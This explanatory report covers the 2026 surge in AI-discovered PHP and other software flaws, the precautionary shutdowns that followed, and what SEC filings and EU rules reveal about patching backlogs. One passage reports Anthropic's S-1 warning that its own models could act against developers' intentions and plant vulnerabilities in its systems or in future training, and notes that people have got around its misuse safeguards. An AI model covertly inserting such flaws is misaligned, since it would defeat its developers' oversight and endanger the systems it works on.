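The best-documented harm in October came from precautionary shutdowns. Nintendo, the Internet Archive and several governments took websites or services offline, and the US National Security Agency urged operators to disconnect unpatched systems. Greig reports that hundreds of sites went offline. Quintin writes that "a large percentage of sites" did, but hundreds would be a tiny fraction of the sites that use PHP. Many small sites may have gone offline unreported, though probably not enough to make up a large percentage.

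Some of these shutdowns may have been unnecessary, since nobody had confirmed a successful attack by the time of the release. They were still reasonable, because owners knew that the flaws were severe and that people were trying to exploit them, and a day offline does less harm to most sites than a break-in.

In *The cyberpocalypse is here*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Shakeel Hashim judges that "defenders just about won the race this time". He argues that the week went about as well as it could have, given the leak, because researchers found the flaws before attackers did and infrastructure providers had more than two months to prepare. Some providers did have that long, but others had much less. Chainguard, for example, had five days. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) similarly describes the process as a model in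 some ways but says it broke down at the end.

Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI executive, was more alarmed. He compared the moment to March 1, 2020, just before the pandemic lockdowns, and wondered whether "internet lockdowns" were a couple of months away. OpenAI says it has already found several other significant vulnerabilities and expects such findings "to increase sharply in the coming months". Hashim also expects more weeks in which websites suddenly go offline for patching.

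The evidence from the first day supports Hashim's judgment about the race to release a fix, but it can't show whether administrators installed the fix before attackers exploited the flaws. Attackers could compare the old and new code only once a fixed version was public, and Jardim says most of them can use AI to build an attack from the differences in under an hour. The important period for unpatched servers therefore began on October 21, just as the reassuring statements about failed attacks were coming out.

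The November fixes support the prediction of repeated emergencies, at least for the people who do the patching. In the same week as PHP, Node.js needed a fix for a separate flaw that OpenAI had found. Then PHP users had to install another set of critical fixes within a month. Repeated shutdowns are less certain, because CVE-2026-115560 was public for 27 days without an official fix, and few businesses could stay offline that long. If flaws like this become common, owners may have to keep running vulnerable sites behind filters and other temporary protection.

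Joshua Saxe, the head of a cybersecurity startup and a former AI security specialist at Meta, thinks that cheaper attacks won't necessarily cause much more damage. In his view, the main difficulty for criminals has always been carrying out a whole operation without getting caught, rather than breaking into a network. For example, if a gang has enough people to extort 20 companies a month, access to 2,000 companies instead of 200 won't increase its income much.

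Saxe's argument is stronger for crimes that need a lot of work after the break-in, such as extortion, than for crimes that software can carry out on thousands of sites at once. For example, an attacker can add a fake login page to every hacked site and collect passwords automatically. Hashim worries about that kind of harm to ordinary people. AI may also make the later stages of a crime easier. The shutdowns did harm even though no criminal had to complete an operation.

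Saxe's argument is about what happens after a criminal gets in, so the lack of confirmed break-ins on October 21 doesn't test it. A proper test would compare the number of servers that attackers compromised with the thefts, extortion and other losses that followed. If attackers compromised many servers but the losses were small, that would support the argument.

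## What company filings disclosed

Break-ins and urgent repairs cost money, so companies' reports to investors may also show signs of strain. US public companies file these reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market and can penalize companies that mislead investors.

AI Weekly's October 19 edition counted 666 companies that had used the phrase "agentic AI", meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself, in such filings. Its examples included the staffing company ManpowerGroup and the drug developer Recursion. The count and examples concern how companies use AI, and don't show whether any of the 666 had trouble fixing flaws.

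The count isn't a reliable measure of AI use either, because companies have a reason to use a phrase that investors like. The SEC worries about "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do, according to *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026), a guide to AI disclosures by the law firm Mayer Brown.

A search of filings for "backlog" mostly finds mentions of orders that companies have received but not yet delivered. A large backlog in this sense is good news.

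### What US rules require

Public companies must describe the main risks to their business, known as risk factors. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* explains that, since December 2023, companies have also had to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. This description goes in the annual report, Form 10-K. A company must also file a notice on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

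The four business days start when the company decides that an incident is material, which can be well after it discovers the incident. Suppose a company found an intruder on Wednesday, October 21, and decided on Tuesday, October 27, that the break-in was material. Its notice would be due on Monday, November 2, 12 days after the discovery. The rule does forbid unreasonable delay in deciding.

None of these rules requires companies to disclose how many unpatched flaws they have or how long the flaws have gone unpatched. An unpatched flaw becomes an incident only when something unauthorized happens on the company's systems. A company that took its website offline on October 21 as a precaution, with no sign of an intruder, probably had no incident to report. The best-documented harm from the PHP flaws may therefore be missing from these notices. Even after a break-in, companies may leave out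 technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response.

The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds illustrates how little a company may have to disclose. Hackers had used SolarWinds' product to get into its customers' networks, and the SEC sued the company in 2023. The complaint quoted an internal document from September 2020 in which staff wrote that the volume of security issues had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve". They were describing a remediation gap years before the surge in AI-found flaws. The company's risk factors had warned about cyberattacks only in general terms. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claims about those warnings, and in 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case.

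### Pressure to change the rules

As of May 2026, the SEC had no disclosure rules specifically about AI, according to Mayer Brown. Companies had to apply the ordinary rules on materiality and fraud.

Much of the pressure on the SEC was for less disclosure. In May 2025, five banking associations asked it to repeal the four-day notice rule. They argued that announcing incidents publicly conflicts with requirements to report them confidentially, according to LexBlog. Financial trade groups were still citing that petition in April 2026, when they asked for wider changes to the disclosure rules in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026).

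The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was also considering cuts to risk factors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*. SEC officials say shorter filings would encourage companies to go public. The traditional complaint that long filings bury important details matters less now that investors can have an AI model read the whole document.

Investors would probably lose little information about patching if risk factors were cut, because these passages are often very general. They would lose more if the four-day notice were repealed, since the notices describe actual events. But the banks' argument about secrecy has some force, and it applies even more strongly to backlogs, because a company that disclosed 4,000 unpatched servers would also be informing attackers.

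The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates repair more directly. It requires companies that make digital products to ensure they have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and to fix newly discovered ones without delay, according to Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). Companies must also notify regulators within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are using. The EU scheduled the notification duty to begin on September 11, 2026, and most of the other duties to begin in December 2027.

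A company with hundreds of confirmed, exploitable flaws left to fix may find the first of these duties very hard to meet. But investors won't learn much about backlogs even under the EU rules, because the notices go to regulators and cover only flaws under attack, which are a tiny share of the total.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026), a company at the center of the surge in AI-found flaws, submitted a confidential draft of its Form S-1 on June 1. A company files this document before first selling shares to the public. The public version came out on October 26.

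Anthropic's S-1 has an unusually long list of risks. It fills about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The section is 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, according to a chart published by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

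Two of the risks relate to software flaws. First, Anthropic writes that attackers have already used AI to discover vulnerabilities, write malicious software and avoid detection in high-profile attacks. This disclosure does not cover repairs.

The other is a warning about Anthropic's own code. Its models write a large and growing share of that code, and the company says a model behaving against its developers' intentions could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". The company describes this only as a possibility and gives no number of flaws.

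Anthropic is more direct about the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing its models. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company calls them "incomplete" and says people have already got around them. Anthropic is admitting an actual weakness, but again not one about patching.

The passages that Nolan and ABC News quote contain much less information about repair than Anthropic's website, where a dashboard shows how few of the flaws reported to open-source projects have a known patch. Those flaws may not seem important to prospective investors in Anthropic, because they are in other people's software. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat filings as a full account of what a company knows about a backlog.

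*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate with some parts that matter, so the length of the risk factors section is a poor measure of how much it reveals. Mills calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger from AI. They can both be right, because a company can warn about far more than its competitors do and still understate how dangerous it believes AI is.

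This was Anthropic's first prospectus, so there is no filing from the year before to compare it with. The shares began trading on November 19, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. As a public company, Anthropic must now file annual reports, which will show whether its warnings change.

### General warnings and actual strain

In a typical annual report from before July 2026, SailPoint, which sells software for controlling who can use a company's systems, wrote that it had not identified any cyber threats that had materially affected it or were reasonably likely to. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* reproduces the statement. SailPoint also said it used parts of a NIST cybersecurity framework, but did not claim to meet any particular technical standard.

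Many companies use similar wording. A company with 50 unpatched flaws and one with 50,000 could both use it truthfully, as long as nothing material had happened or seemed likely to.

When a company moves from warning that something could happen to reporting that it did, the change can tell readers more than the warning itself. For example, "attackers could get into our systems" might become "attackers got into our systems in May". The difference has legal consequences. In 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two break-ins. For patching, the equivalent change would be from "we may be unable to fix vulnerabilities promptly" to "we delayed two products because our engineers were fixing vulnerabilities".

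SailPoint's statement and the quoted parts of Anthropic's prospectus contain nothing like that second sentence. But two companies are too few to show how businesses in general described the surge to investors.

Clearer statements about a backlog come from outside company filings. On March 18, 2026, the credit-rating agency Moody's published *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them*, seven months before AI Weekly's almost identical headline. Moody's described a "growing vulnerability backlog" and a widening gap between how long attackers need to exploit a flaw and how long companies need to patch it.

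The Moody's report is less useful as support for AI Weekly because it predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. It contains evidence of an existing backlog, but Moody's couldn't have measured the summer's surge. Moody's also complained that low-quality AI reports were wasting the time of people who fix flaws, as curl's maintainers had found in 2025.

Moody's expected secure coding to reduce the backlog, though better coding does nothing about the flaws already in old software.

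Moody's is a credit-rating agency concerned mainly with whether borrowers can repay their debts, so it has less reason than a security vendor to exaggerate the problem. But it isn't completely disinterested, because it invested $250 million in the cybersecurity ratings company BitSight in 2021.

Security vendors have a more obvious interest. Tenable (2026), which sells tools for finding and ranking security weaknesses, said in February that organizations were taking on cyber risks faster than they could deal with them, and that 86% had installed outside code packages with critical vulnerabilities.

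That percentage sounds alarming, but one bad package is enough to put an organization in the 86%. If 1 package in 500 had a critical flaw, and flaws were independent, the chance that a company using 1,000 packages had at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1/500)^1,000,

or about 86%. The same result could come from companies with hundreds of flawed packages each. Tenable's figure therefore doesn't reveal how large the backlogs were, or whether they were growing.

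There is also at least one direct report of strain, in *‘Nobody's Ready’*, Holmes's article about companies spending more on security because of AI-found bugs. Vijay Rayapati, the chief executive of the software startup Atomicwork, told a team of roughly 30 engineers to drop everything and put security first after several security incidents within 48 hours. If those engineers each cost $150,000 a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, one week of their time would cost about $87,000. The delay to the company's other work could cost more. Startups like Atomicwork generally don't have to report such incidents or costs to the SEC.

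Companies can spend more on security without fixing more flaws. If customers buy better scanners but hire nobody to deal with the results, vendors' sales and customers' backlogs will both rise. Vendors' statements to investors about strong demand would therefore be better evidence that customers are worried than that they have fallen behind.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A repair problem can be serious for engineers but too small to matter to investors. Accountants often use 5% of profit as a first rough test of whether an amount is material, though smaller amounts can be material for other reasons. For a company with a yearly profit of $1 billion, that threshold is $50 million. Moving 300 engineers to repair work for a year, at $150,000 each, would cost $45 million and stay below it.

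The cost of security repairs might not show up in a company's accounts, because the company was already paying the engineers who made them. Investors would be more likely to notice a late product, as PostgreSQL's users did, and the company wouldn't have to say that security repairs had caused the delay.

Timing is another reason for the silence. Much of the surge came between July and October, when few large technology companies publish annual reports.

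| Company | Fiscal year ends | Usual time of the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and Fortinet | December | Around February |
| Oracle | May | June |
| Microsoft | June | Late July |
| Cisco and Palo Alto Networks | July | Late August or early September |

On this schedule, all six companies would have published their 2026 reports before Microsoft's October release and the PHP emergency. Alphabet and Fortinet would have published theirs before Mythos Preview. Companies also file quarterly reports, but they need to update their risk factors in them only for material changes.

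Companies also have more to lose than to gain from giving details. A general warning has almost no downside and offers some protection if shareholders sue after an attack. A specific figure for unpatched flaws could help attackers, worry customers and give those shareholders something to quote in court, so a company with a large backlog has good reasons not to disclose it. A company with a small backlog might be happy to advertise it, but may not have a reliable count, and the number could look much worse a year later.

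The next round of annual reports, mostly due in early 2027, should be more informative. Anyone can search the full text of filings on the SEC's website, and it would be most useful to compare each company's wording with its report from the year before. A new sentence about delayed products or added repair staff would be better evidence of strain than another 666 companies using the same phrase.
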